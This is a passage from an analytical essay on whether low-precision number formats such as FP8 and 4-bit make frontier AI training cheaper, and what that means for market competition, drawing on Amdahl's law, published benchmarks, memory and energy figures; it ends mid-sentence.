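
Even if several companies can afford a frontier run, they may not all recoup the cost. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out that pretraining is a large fixed cost, which a developer pays once however many customers it has. Adapting the model to a particular use or running it for one more customer costs much less. A $1 billion run costs $10 per customer for a developer with 100 million customers and $1,000 for one with a million. Developers therefore benefit from economies of scale. They also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can edit text, plan holidays and find errors in code.

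Suppose developers together earn $6 billion a year after paying to run their models, and a competitive model costs $1 billion a year to train. At most six developers can cover their costs. If low-precision training halved that training cost and nothing else changed, the market could support twelve. But if the existing six spent the savings on better models, as Amodei expects, a competitive model would still cost $1 billion a year to train, and the market would still support only six. The number would rise only if the better models brought in more revenue.

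Korinek and Vipra write that rising frontier training costs push the market towards a natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. But better models also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster. They add that the leader also benefits from using its best model to help develop the next one.

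So far no single company has come to dominate the market. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and competition had pushed prices close to the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which shows that a newcomer can enter if it has enough money. According to Stellar Moments, Amodei expects three or four companies protected by very high barriers to entry and selling somewhat different products.

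### Buyers who need only a fixed level of capability

This argument assumes that further improvements in performance remain valuable. As in the chess example, some buyers have no use for better performance beyond a certain level. Pilz and colleagues point out that at such a ceiling, the performance effect is worth little to the leader, while the access effect continues to bring in competitors. Who can compete then depends on who can afford to train a good enough model, however much OpenAI spends.

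Much of the demand is for models weaker than the best available. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, but that much weaker ones dominated role-play and translation. When all the tokens in their data are ranked by the intelligence of the model that handled them, even the model at the 90th percentile was well below the best available. The number of organisations offering models on the market nearly doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85, and most of the entrants released open models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts eight developers offering the best performance available at some price, up from two three years earlier, though it still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

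The market may therefore split. In a Toulouse School of Economics model described in *How should AI be priced?*, customers who get little value from AI switch to cheap open models, those who get a lot stay with premium ones, and the premium developer cuts prices for those in between. Low-precision training could then increase competition in the lower part of the market without threatening the largest developers in the upper part.

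But entering the lower part may not be profitable. As more developers reach a fixed level of capability, its price falls, and a newcomer has to recover its training costs at that lower price. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar intelligence. A company that only needs that level can usually download a model some months behind the frontier instead of training its own. Companies are most likely to benefit if they have a reason to train that doesn't depend on selling the model, such as unusual data or a product that existing models serve badly. Even among these companies, larger ones have an advantage. Tucker and colleagues note that a model that increases users' engagement by 5% is worth more to a company with more users.

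## The view that arithmetic is too small a part of the cost

The hopeful view and the view that OpenAI gains most both depend on low precision making training much cheaper. There is reason to doubt that it does, because multiplication is only part of what a developer pays for, and after 4-bit numbers there are few bits left to remove.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a training run takes time T in BF16 and spends a share p of it on multiplications that could use a shorter format. If the shorter format makes them k times as fast, they take pT/k, and the rest of the run still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up of the whole run:

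speed-up = T ÷ ((1 − p)T + pT/k) = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a run takes 100 hours and p = 0.6, multiplication takes 60 of those hours. Doubling the speed of multiplication cuts it to 30 hours and the run to 70, a speed-up of 1.43. Making it six times as fast cuts it to 10 hours and the run to 50. At a fixed hourly price, the run then costs half as much, not a sixth. Even if multiplication took no time, the run would still take 40 hours.

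| Share p | Speed-up at k = 2 | Speed-up at k = 6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.43 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 4 | 10 |

Converting numbers to the shorter format also takes time. If it adds 5 hours, the 50-hour run takes 55 hours and the speed-up falls from 2 to 1.82.

NVIDIA's results for its 8-billion-parameter model fit the formula well. The B200's peak rate doubles in 8 bits and quadruples in 4, and the measured speed-ups of 1.32 and 1.59 both imply that p is about 0.49. This is only an effective share, since it assumes that conversion takes no time and that the multiplications speed up by the full peak ratio. But if it's roughly right, no number format could make training this model more than about twice as fast.

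The linear layers' share of a model's multiplications depends on the model's size and on how many tokens it can look back on. Malekar, Elbtity and Zand (2024), in *MatMul or No MatMul in the Era of 1-bit LLMs*, applied Amdahl's law to models whose linear layers use 1-bit weights while attention stays in higher precision. In Meta's OPT models, which they studied, each layer needs 12d² multiplications per token in its linear parts and 2dl in attention, where d is the number of values that represent a token and l is the number of tokens the model can look back on. The linear parts' share is therefore 6d ÷ (6d + l). When l is 4,096, the share is 60% for the model with 350 million parameters, 86% for the one with 6.7 billion and 93% for the one with 66 billion. When l is 32,768, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's share drops to 43%.

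These are shares of multiplications rather than time, but they suggest that low precision may favour developers of large models. With k = 6, arithmetic would run twice as fast for the smallest of those three models and about 4.5 times as fast for the largest. Larger models also need more communication between chips, which works against this advantage.

### From the run to the budget

The same formula applies to a developer's budget, where p is the share spent on training runs. Suppose a company spends $30 million of its $100 million budget on the training runs behind its products and the rest on experiments, staff, data and serving customers. If low precision halves the cost of those runs, the company spends $85 million in total. If those runs were free, it would still spend $70 million. A competitor with $50 million couldn't afford to copy the company in either case.

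This split is hypothetical, and the result depends on what counts as training. Most experiments are also training runs. If they account for another $40 million and their cost also halves, the total falls to $65 million. But many experiments use small models, which may gain less by the calculation above. Under the formula, a group that spends nearly all its money renting chips for one run saves a larger share of its budget, close to the share it saves on the run itself.

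### Few bits left to remove

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible. If each of those two doubled the speed of multiplication, 1-bit arithmetic would be four times as fast as 4-bit. That would cut multiplication in the 50-hour run from 10 hours to 2.5 and shorten the run to 42.5 hours, a further saving of 15%.

Tim Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, made a broader version of this argument in a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He thinks GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, and that chip designers have since relied on "one-off features that exhaust quickly". His list includes 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, and faster memory. He expects any further change of format to save memory but lose speed, or the reverse. The underlying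 problem is moving data. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic more than memory, so a designer can easily give a chip more arithmetic capacity than its memory can supply with numbers.

Dettmers has worked on low-precision methods for years, and his techniques for storing models in few bits are widely used. He writes that he left the field in 2024 partly because its returns were diminishing. But the study he relies on for the best formats was about running finished models. Training is a different problem because gradients must also remain accurate enough after rounding. His wider forecast, that scaling had a year or two left and was already bringing little, looks poor after the progress of 2026, but his claim about number formats doesn't depend on it.

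He also doesn't think the end of hardware gains protects the largest developers. Their data centres could become a liability if new chips stop making scaling cheaper, and he says Moonshot AI and Z.ai, another Chinese company, have reached frontier performance with few resources. His evidence for that performance is thin, as he mentions only that he prefers a Moonshot model for coding. But someone can accept that low precision has few gains left to offer and still expect more developers to be able to train frontier models for other reasons.

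Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to find out how far the bits can fall before training stops getting cheaper. They trained 465 small language models in 3 to 16 bits and found that rounding acts like a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters and P bits per number performs like a full-precision model with

N_eff ≈ N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube appears because they rounded three things: the weights, the values passing between layers, and the values inside attention. Fewer bits make each operation cheaper roughly in proportion to P, but N_eff shrinks slowly at first and then steeply. They estimated that 7 or 8 bits gave the best model for a given amount of computing.

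They calculated that below 4 bits, a developer would need more than four times as many parameters to make up for the rounding. An operation at 3 bits costs 3/16 as much as one at 16 bits, so training a model four times as large on the same data would cost at least 75% as much as training the original at 16 bits. Training at 8 bits would cost less than that.

I would be wrong to lean on the exact figures, and Kumar and colleagues warn against it themselves.

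They fitted the equation to models of up to 220 million parameters, using integer formats and rounding numbers only in the forward pass. NVIDIA's later 4-bit runs used block scaling and kept sensitive layers in BF16, which may push the best precision lower. Nobody has yet made a similar case for 2 bits. In October 2026, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) was still comparing ways to make 4-bit training accurate, on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

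### Training below four bits

Several groups have trained language models with 1-bit or ternary weights, but most of the savings come after training, when people run the models. *BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used weights of +1 or −1, multiplied by a shared scale. Later versions added 0, and researchers call these 1.58-bit models because a weight with three possible values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

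To make weights ternary, the training program divides them by their average magnitude and rounds each result to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. The numbers 0.2, −0.9, 1.4 and 3.4 from the earlier example have an average magnitude of 1.475, so they become 0, −1, 1 and 1. When the program multiplies these by the average to recover the weights, both 1.4 and 3.4 become 1.475.

Like the 4-bit methods, BitNet applies its updates to a high-precision master copy of the weights. In the backward pass, it ignores the rounding when it computes the gradients, which also stay in high precision.

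That is why training gets little or no cheaper. As Kumar and colleagues point out, GPUs need both inputs to a multiplication in the same format, so the chip has to expand a 1-bit weight to match the longer number it multiplies. *DoReFa-Net* (2016) described a related problem in image-recognition networks, where the backward pass takes most of the training time if the weights are binary but the gradients are full-precision. Two of the three multiplications in each layer are in that pass, so even an instant forward pass would make the arithmetic only 1.5 times as fast.

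The resulting models can be good for their size. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), a ternary model trained on 2 trillion tokens beat StableLM-3B, a leading open model of its size, on every task tested. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ternary model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.2 across the report's tests, against 55.2 for the best of five conventional models, and its weights took up 0.4 gigabytes instead of 2.6. But by the usual rule its training took 6 × 2 billion × 4 trillion = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, the same as any model of that size trained on that much data. Current GPUs have no fast circuits for multiplying ternary weights by 8-bit values, so even running such a model quickly requires special software.

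Ternary training may even cost slightly more. The Chinese open-source group OpenBMB trained ternary models on Huawei's chips, and a summary of *BitCPM-CANN* puts the extra cost of training at 4.5%. The group's *BitCPM4-CANN-8B* reports that the models with 1 to 8 billion parameters kept about 96% to 97% of full-precision performance with a sixth of the memory.

Other developers start from a model that someone else has already trained. *CAT-Q* (2026) reports that a method called Tequila needs 10 billion tokens of retraining to make an existing model ternary, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. The 1-bit model in *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit* derives from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* reports that this 1-bit model is about 3.9 gigabytes and fits on an iPhone. This lets more people use a strong model, but Alibaba still had to pay for the pretraining.

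To speed up training itself, a developer also has to use fewer bits for the gradients. In *1-Bit FQT*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) cut them to an average of 1 bit by randomly discarding most of them, favoring the larger ones, and storing the rest in more bits. Training ran up to 5.13 times as fast as in 32 bits, and accuracy fell by about 5% on average. But they were fine-tuning small image-recognition models that were already binary, on devices such as the Raspberry Pi, which is very different from pretraining a language model.

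The analysis also shows why gradients are so hard to represent in fewer bits. Rounding them up or down at random makes the errors average to zero, but with b bits, the bound on the errors' variance is proportional to 1/(2^b − 1)². Going from 4 bits to 2 multiplies this bound by 25, and going from 4 bits to 1 multiplies it by 225.

### Speeding up the rest of the run

Amdahl's law sets a firm limit only if the rest of the run stays the same. Suppose engineers also halve the other 40 hours in the 100-hour example. That change alone cuts the run to 80 hours, a speed-up of 1.25. Combined with multiplication that is six times as fast, it cuts the run to 20 + 10 = 30 hours, a speed-up of 3.33, which is more than the product of the separate gains (2 × 1.25 = 2.5).

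A method that halves the number of training tokens shortens every part of the run, so it would also halve the 50-hour low-precision run to 25 hours. Methods that reduce only the time spent on multiplication save less when combined with low precision, which has already shortened that part. For example, a model design that needs half as many multiplications would cut the original run from 100 hours to 70, but the low-precision run only from 50 to 45.

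Training seems to lose a lot of chip time that could be recovered. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply to Dettmers by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level GPU software. Fu says that leading training runs, such as DeepSeek-V3's, often achieve only about 20% of the chips' peak rate, and that better software and 4-bit training could bring large gains. Together AI sells computing, so it has a commercial interest in this optimism, but such low utilisation does leave real room for improvement.

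Dettmers and Fu debated the point on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the limits on moving data and Fu the performance that developers leave unused. How much software can help depends largely on why the chips are idle. Software can remove needless trips to memory but can't make the memory itself faster. Even perfect utilisation would be only five times better than 20%, so this gain is also limited.

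NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* describes a chip that converts numbers to NVFP4 as part of the multiplication routine. This avoids an extra pass over memory and removes much of the overhead that low precision adds. Moving attention into a low-precision format would raise p, the share of running time that low precision speeds up. If p rose from 0.6 to 0.8, a sixfold speedup in multiplication would make the run three times as fast instead of twice as fast.

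Chips designed around short formats don't necessarily make training much faster. Blackwell Ultra raised the 4-bit peak from four times the BF16 rate to six. If multiplication takes 60% of the time in a BF16 run (p = 0.6), that increase makes 4-bit multiplication 50% faster but the whole run only 10% faster. A new chip helps more if its memory and its links to other chips also improve.

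## How much time, memory and energy lower precision saves

Several groups have timed whole training steps in 16, 8 and 4 bits on the same chips. Eight-bit formats usually made training 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as BF16, although the chips' peak rate is twice as high in 8 bits. Four-bit formats usually made it 1.4 to 2 times as fast as BF16, although the peak rate is at least four times as high. The speedup depends on the model, the number of chips and, above all, the software.

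### Where the time goes in an 8-bit step

The Allen Institute for AI trains its open Olmo models with software called Olmo-core. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports how fast Olmo-core trained a small mixture-of-experts model on four B300 chips. The model had 13 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active. Each chip processed 54,740 tokens per second in BF16 and about 21% more in MXFP8.

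They used MXFP8 for the linear layers that every token passes through, the experts' linear layers, and the transfers that carry tokens to experts on other chips. In BF16, these operations took 65% of the chip's total operation time. MXFP8 can at best roughly halve that time, so by Amdahl's law the maximum speedup is 1 ÷ (0.35 + 0.65/2) = 1.48. The table shows how the gain falls below that limit, with the BF16 time set at 100.

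| | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 100 | 1 |
| If the three kinds of work take half as long | 67.5 | 1.48 |
| With conversion to and from MXFP8 (10.3) | 77.8 | 1.29 |
| Measured time during which the chip was busy | 79.8 | 1.25 |
| Measured training time | 82.6 | 1.21 |

Conversion accounts for about two thirds of the shortfall. The rest is harder to attribute because the second and third rows add up the durations of separate operations, some of which run at the same time. Shortening one operation saves no time if the chip is still busy with another. Tao and colleagues found that the total duration was a quarter lower than in BF16, but the time the chip spent busy fell by only a fifth. The last step, from 79.8 to 82.6, probably reflects time the chip spends waiting for instructions, which a shorter format doesn't reduce.

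The software kept much of the model in higher precision, using BF16 for the multiplications inside attention and for values passing between the main parts of the model, and FP32 for adding up gradients and updating weights. When Tao and colleagues used MXFP8 only for attention's linear layers, the chip's busy time fell by just 1.3%, because converting between formats took up most of the time saved.

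The experts' weight-gradient multiplication also stayed in BF16 because of how block scaling works. In the forward pass, each scale covers a block of 32 values from one token. The weight gradient sums products across tokens, so it needs blocks that each span 32 tokens, and the existing scales don't fit those blocks. Tao and colleagues found that converting the values back to BF16 was faster than using the MXFP8 routine they had tried.

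A speed-up of 1.21 times would cut the cost of the follower's run described earlier from $8.7 million to about $7.2 million. The saving is useful, but a company that couldn't raise $8.7 million is unlikely to find it much easier to raise $7.2 million.

### Why larger matrices gain more

Suppose a layer takes K numbers for each of M tokens and produces N numbers per token. The multiplication needs 2 × M × K × N operations. The program converts the weights once per update and reuses them, so for each multiplication it has to convert only the M × K input values. Each converted input is used in 2N operations. When N is small, the chip spends a lot of time on conversion relative to multiplication.

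Tao and colleagues measured this on a single B300, with 32,768 tokens divided evenly among 16 experts. Speeds are relative to BF16, so anything below 1 is a slowdown.

| Inputs → outputs | Inputs already in MXFP8 | Conversion included |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 → 1,024 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 2,048 → 2,048 | 1.31 | 0.91 |
| 4,096 → 4,096 | 1.70 | 1.43 |
| 8,192 → 4,096 | 1.76 | 1.46 |
| 16,384 → 2,048 | 1.77 | 1.12 |

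For the smallest layer, MXFP8 takes about three times as long as BF16. Low precision may therefore give little speedup, or even slow training down, if a developer divides a model into many narrow experts, even with the same total number of operations. Speed also depends on the number of tokens. In another test, for the 4,096 → 4,096 shape, MXFP8 was faster than BF16 only with at least 16,384 tokens when conversion time was included.

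Larger models have wider layers, so they should gain more, and tests on H100s support this. NVIDIA measured the speed-up of FP8 over BF16 for three Llama models. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports utilisation, from which we can calculate the speed-up because the H100's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, utilisation was 39.5% in FP8 and 54% in BF16, so training in FP8 was 2 × 39.5 ÷ 54 = 1.46 times as fast.

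| Model | NVIDIA | From Patel and Nishball's utilisation figures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.30 | |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.43 | 1.32 to 1.40 |
| GPT-3 175B | | 1.46 |
| Llama 3 405B | 1.53 | 1.59 |

The two columns are not fully independent, because Patel and Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis used NVIDIA's benchmark scripts and results from its own cluster. On the newer B200, NVIDIA found a narrower range for MXFP8, from 1.28 to 1.37, with the largest gain for a 340-billion-parameter model.

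*LLMQ* (2025), which describes training software for consumer graphics cards, reports that FP8 speeds up training of sufficiently large models by about 50%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 39.2 billion of the 43.1 billion operations it counts ran in FP8, while the output layer and attention stayed in BF16. If the FP8 operations ran twice as fast and converting between formats took no time, the speed-up would be 83%.

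All these ratios also depend on how good the BF16 software is. According to Patel and Nishball, better software raised BF16 utilisation on the GPT-3 test from 34% to 54% during 2024, and FP8 utilisation from 29.5% to 39.5%. As a result, FP8's speed advantage over BF16 fell from 1.74 times to 1.46 times. Better software alone made BF16 training 1.59 times as fast over the year, a larger gain than switching to FP8 gave at the end of the year.

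### Four bits and custom software

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) gives the widest range of 4-bit results for a single model. Hu timed a Llama-type model with 8 billion parameters on GB200 chips, whose peak throughput in 4-bit is four times their BF16 peak.

| Method | Tokens per second per chip | Speed-up over BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's standard software | 27,600 | 1.47 |
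| The same, with the last 4 of 32 layers in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 |
| NVFP4, custom code | 32,500 | 1.73 |
| MXFP4, custom code | 37,900 | 2.01 |

The custom code is faster because it moves less data. Normally, one program writes a layer's result to the chip's main memory in BF16, a second reads it back to compute the scales, and further steps pack the 4-bit values and arrange them for the next multiplication. Hu's programs compute the scales and pack the values while the result is still on the processor, so they don't need to write the BF16 version to main memory and read it back.

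The difference between the two custom versions comes from the scales. An MXFP4 scale depends on 32 values, so a program can finish it as soon as it has computed them. NVFP4 also needs a scale for the entire matrix. This scale helps it represent numbers accurately but slows it down, because the program can't find the largest value until it has processed the whole matrix. Doing other work in the meantime can offset some of the delay.

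Hu's comparison somewhat favours the custom code, which processed four sequences at a time on each chip, compared with two for BF16 and NVIDIA's software. The BF16 run also repeated the forward pass for four of its 32 layers to save memory, while the others repeated it for one. The forward pass is a third of the arithmetic, so the three extra layers add only about 3% to the BF16 run's total. A more serious drawback is that the fastest version ended with the largest loss gap of all the methods tested.

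All of Hu's methods left the output layer in BF16, and these tests also left attention in BF16, which limits how much faster the model can get. By his count, the model needs 57.9 billion operations per token, of which the 4-bit linear layers account for 72%, attention for 22% and the output layer for 5%. Making the linear layers four times as fast would therefore speed up the whole model by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (0.28 + 0.72/4) ≈ 2.2. The count includes every pair of tokens in a text, but a program can skip the pairs in which a token would attend to a later one, which raises the limit to about 2.6. The custom code already achieves most of the speedup possible from 4-bit linear layers in this model, while NVIDIA's standard software achieves much less.

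If the same speed-ups held on B300s, the $2.17 million run for the 12-billion-parameter model would cost $1.48 million with the standard software and $1.08 million with Hu's fastest code. Reaching the lower figure requires someone who can write such code or adapt Hu's public code.

### Attention resists

Hu (2026) also tried moving attention to 4 bits, in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*. Attention consists of two matrix multiplications with a step between them called softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Hu explains that 4-bit circuits speed up the multiplications but not softmax. The chip has to find the largest score, compute exponentials, choose scales and pack the probabilities into 4 bits before the second multiplication can begin. As the multiplications get faster, this middle step takes up most of the time.

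The method ran attention up to 2.13 times as fast as BF16 in finished models. In training, it used a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, and a complete update of an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip ran at most 1.14 times as fast. Training broke down every time the attention probabilities and the values they multiply were in MXFP4, so the longer runs kept both in FP8.

### Communication between chips

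A large run spreads the model and its data over thousands of chips, which have to exchange tokens and gradients. Training programs are designed to make these transfers while the chips are multiplying, so that the transfers don't lengthen the run. Faster multiplication leaves less time for this overlap.

This effect may appear in Patel and Nishball's figures for Llama 3 70B. When the number of H100s rose from 64 to 2,048, utilisation fell from 38.1% to 35.5% in FP8 but only from 54.5% to 53.7% in BF16. FP8's speed-up over BF16 therefore fell from 1.40 times to 1.32 times.

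Lower precision can also shrink some data transfers. A block of 32 numbers takes 33 bytes in MXFP8 and 64 in BF16, so sending a token to an expert takes 48% fewer bytes. In the Olmo-core test, the operations that moved this data took 41% less time. But Tao and colleagues still combined gradients from different chips in high precision, so that traffic didn't shrink. Their test also used only four chips, so it is weak evidence about communication between machines.

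### A 4-bit forward pass in a large model

Inkling 2 Small is much larger than the models in these tests. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. The lab ran only the expert layers in 4 bits, and only in the forward pass. Before the backward pass, which uses MXFP8, the software converts values to a new set of blocks and rounds them up or down at random. The engineers also wrote a dedicated program for 4-bit multiplication. Once it was running, communication between chips became a bottleneck, so they used fewer bits for the numbers that the chips send one another.

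This made pretraining 8% faster and reinforcement learning 20% faster than using MXFP8 throughout. These gains look smaller than Hu's partly because the baseline was an 8-bit run, which already had some of the speedup from lower precision. If MXFP8 sped up this model as much as it did Olmo-core's, the whole recipe would be about 1.3 times as fast as BF16.

Even so, the 8% speedup is well below the 29% limit that applies when a third of the arithmetic runs three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, making only 11% of the MXFP8 run three times as fast would give the same speedup. Attention and the other layers outside the experts were unchanged, and conversion and communication also took time.

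Reinforcement learning gains more because much of it is generating text, where lower-precision weights also take less time to fetch from memory. In Thinking Machines Lab's training, each attempt at a task runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Generating text also needs no backward pass, so the part of training that stays in 8 bits matters less. Using the same formats from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning also means that the finished 4-bit model needs no separate adjustment before release.

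Storing only the experts in 4 bits achieves most of the available memory saving. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for running language models, calculated that experts hold 97.8% of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters. They take up 677 gigabytes in MXFP8 and 369 in NVFP4. With the experts in NVFP4 and the remaining weights in BF16, the model would fit on two Blackwell Ultra chips instead of the three needed with MXFP8 experts, not counting the memory needed for the text it generates. A developer can use the freed memory to generate more attempts at once.

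### Memory during training

Lower precision saves much less memory during training, because the master copy of the weights and the running averages take 12 bytes per parameter in any format. The table adds the bytes per parameter for the weights used in multiplications and for the gradient, which Olmo-core keeps in FP32.

| | BF16 | MXFP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for multiplication | 2 | 2.06 | 1.13 |
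| Gradient | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Master copy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two running averages | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 18.06 | 17.13 |

MXFP8 weights take slightly more space than BF16 weights because the program keeps two copies. The forward pass multiplies by W and the backward pass by its transpose, and the two need blocks that run in different directions. Each copy takes 33/32 bytes per value, so two take 2.06 bytes, compared with 2 bytes for BF16. The NVFP4 column also assumes two copies, each taking 4.5 bits per value.

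A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 18 terabytes for all this in BF16, which would fill the memory of 63 Blackwell Ultra chips. With NVFP4, it would still fill 60. Low precision shortens how long a developer has to rent a cluster, but it barely changes the size of the smallest cluster that can hold the model. Saved copies of a run don't shrink at all, because they contain only the FP32 numbers. For a model with 166.7 billion parameters, Tao and colleagues' saved copy took up 1,863 GiB (about 2 terabytes).

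Some 4-bit programs keep the BF16 weights as well, so the 4-bit copies take up additional memory. In Hu's tests, memory use rose from 101 GiB per chip in BF16 to 126 GiB with NVIDIA's NVFP4 software. Part of that increase came from recomputing fewer layers.

The larger savings are in temporary data. The forward pass produces intermediate values, called activations, that the backward pass needs later. Activations take 48% less space in MXFP8 than in BF16. In a BF16 run of Olmo-core on four chips, memory use peaked at 103 GiB per chip. Persistent data took up 62 GiB, and the other 41 GiB was temporary data, mostly activations. If all 41 GiB shrank by 48%, the peak would fall by about 19%.

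The actual memory saving is smaller because an MXFP8 copy of an activation increases memory use when another operation still needs the BF16 version. For this reason, Tao and colleagues left the input to one of the layers within attention in BF16. They cut the buffers for sending tokens to experts from 5 GiB to 2.8 GiB.

Freeing memory can also save time. When activations don't fit in memory, developers discard them and recompute them by repeating parts of the forward pass. In the same BF16 setup, doing this for every layer freed 26 GiB but cut training speed by 21%. A developer who could stop recomputing would train 1.27 times as fast, a bigger gain than MXFP8 itself gave. Freed memory may have helped in NVIDIA's test of its 8-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA processed four sequences at a time in NVFP4 and two in BF16, so some of the 1.59-fold speed-up probably came from the larger batch.

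For very large models, lower precision may not save enough memory to avoid recomputation. Tao and colleagues trained a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512 B300s in MXFP8 and still had to recompute every layer. Each chip did 858 trillion useful operations per second, hardly more than the 843 to 855 trillion they recorded for BF16 models about a tenth of the size, which needed no recomputation. These runs differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of MXFP8. *LLMQ* describes a case where recomputing whole layers removes the memory saving altogether, because the values that still have to be stored are in BF16 and FP8 needs extra buffers for conversion.

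### Energy per run and power draw

The energy needed to train on one token is the cluster's power divided by the number of tokens it processes per second. Patel and Nishball estimated this for GPT-3 on 128 H100s, counting the network, storage and cooling as well as the chips. Their estimate was 3.63 joules per token in BF16 and 2.46 in FP8, a saving of 32%. For GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, that is about 303,000 kilowatt-hours in BF16 and 205,000 in FP8.

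The energy ratio, 1.48, is nearly the same as the speed-up, 1.46, so in effect the FP8 run uses less energy because it finishes sooner. Power was estimated, not metered, so these figures can't show whether an FP8 cluster draws more or less power than a BF16 one.

Patel and Nishball estimate that training Llama 3 405B in BF16 takes 8.8 joules per token, or 37 gigawatt-hours for 15 trillion tokens. If FP8 ran 1.59 times as fast, as their utilisation figures imply, and drew the same power, the run would take roughly 23 gigawatt-hours. Communication between chips adds to the energy used. For Llama 3 70B in FP8, using 2,048 chips instead of 64 raised the energy for the run by about 7%.

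An 8-bit multiplication should need less energy than a 16-bit one, since it moves and combines fewer bits. But the chip also does more of them each second, so its power draw may not change. Chips also slow down when they reach their power limit. When Tao and colleagues ran very large BF16 multiplications on B300s, the power limit was active almost constantly. The typical clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz, and throughput fell by 15%. A format that uses less energy per operation could let a power-limited chip run at a higher clock speed, which would make training faster at the same power.

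The values in the matrices can also affect measured speed. In another test by Tao and colleagues, a set of expert multiplications took 31.1 milliseconds with randomly distributed weights and 18.9 milliseconds with weights of zero, although the matrices had the same size and format. They did not establish why, but the difference is larger than the gain from MXFP8 in their training test. A benchmark that fills its matrices with placeholder values could therefore be badly misleading.

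Lower precision may not reduce a developer's total electricity use, because the developer can use the time saved for more training. A cluster that draws 2 megawatts and takes 100 hours to complete a BF16 run uses 200 megawatt-hours. If lower precision makes the run 1.21 times as fast, it takes about 83 hours and 165 megawatt-hours. If the developer uses the other 17 hours for more training, the cluster still uses 200 megawatt-hours in 100 hours and needs the same 2-megawatt connection. Lower precision therefore allows more training with a fixed power supply, which matters to developers who can't get a larger one.

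*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) measured GPU energy use in 28 pairs of BF16 and FP8 text-generation runs. FP8 used 27% less energy on average, with almost no change in test scores. The saving was 21% on a server with eight H100s and 31% on a workstation card. These figures exclude energy used by the rest of the machine, and they apply to the text generation in reinforcement learning, not to pretraining.

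FP8 saves energy only when the chips have enough work. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that with 8 to 16 requests at a time, FP8 used as much as 56% more energy than BF16 and was up to 26% slower, because format conversion took extra time and there was too little work to keep the faster circuits busy. As the number of simultaneous requests grew, FP8 first became faster than BF16 and then used less energy.

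## Whether model quality holds at eight and four bits

Training that runs 1.5 times as fast saves no time if rounding errors make the model need 1.5 times as much of it. Researchers usually measure this damage as a loss gap, the percentage by which a low-precision model's loss exceeds that of the same model trained in a higher precision. Training at 8 bits is largely uncontroversial. NVIDIA's paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes it as widely adopted and uses an FP8 run as the standard for judging a 4-bit one. At 4 bits, the published gaps range from about 0.3% to more than 6%, depending mostly on the method.

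### What the early scaling laws predicted

Kumar and colleagues modeled rounding as a loss of parameters and estimated that the best precision is 7 or 8 bits. If the compute an operation takes is proportional to its bits, halving the bits allows twice as many parameters for the same compute. The best precision therefore gives the most effective parameters per bit. The table applies their formula with γ, the sensitivity to rounding, set to 4. This value is illustrative and puts the optimum at 7.6 bits.

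| Bits | Share of parameters that remain effective | Effective parameters for the same compute (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.83 |

This formula doesn't depend on the budget, so it gives the same best precision for a university as for OpenAI. But Kumar and colleagues found that when developers fix the model's size in advance and spend any extra money on training data, the best precision rises with the logarithm of compute. This matters for smaller companies, which often train a small model on a lot of text because small models are cheap to run. Meta also did this with its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which it trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

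Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, gave a stronger warning about data. They trained 366 models with simulated floating-point formats and fitted this equation:

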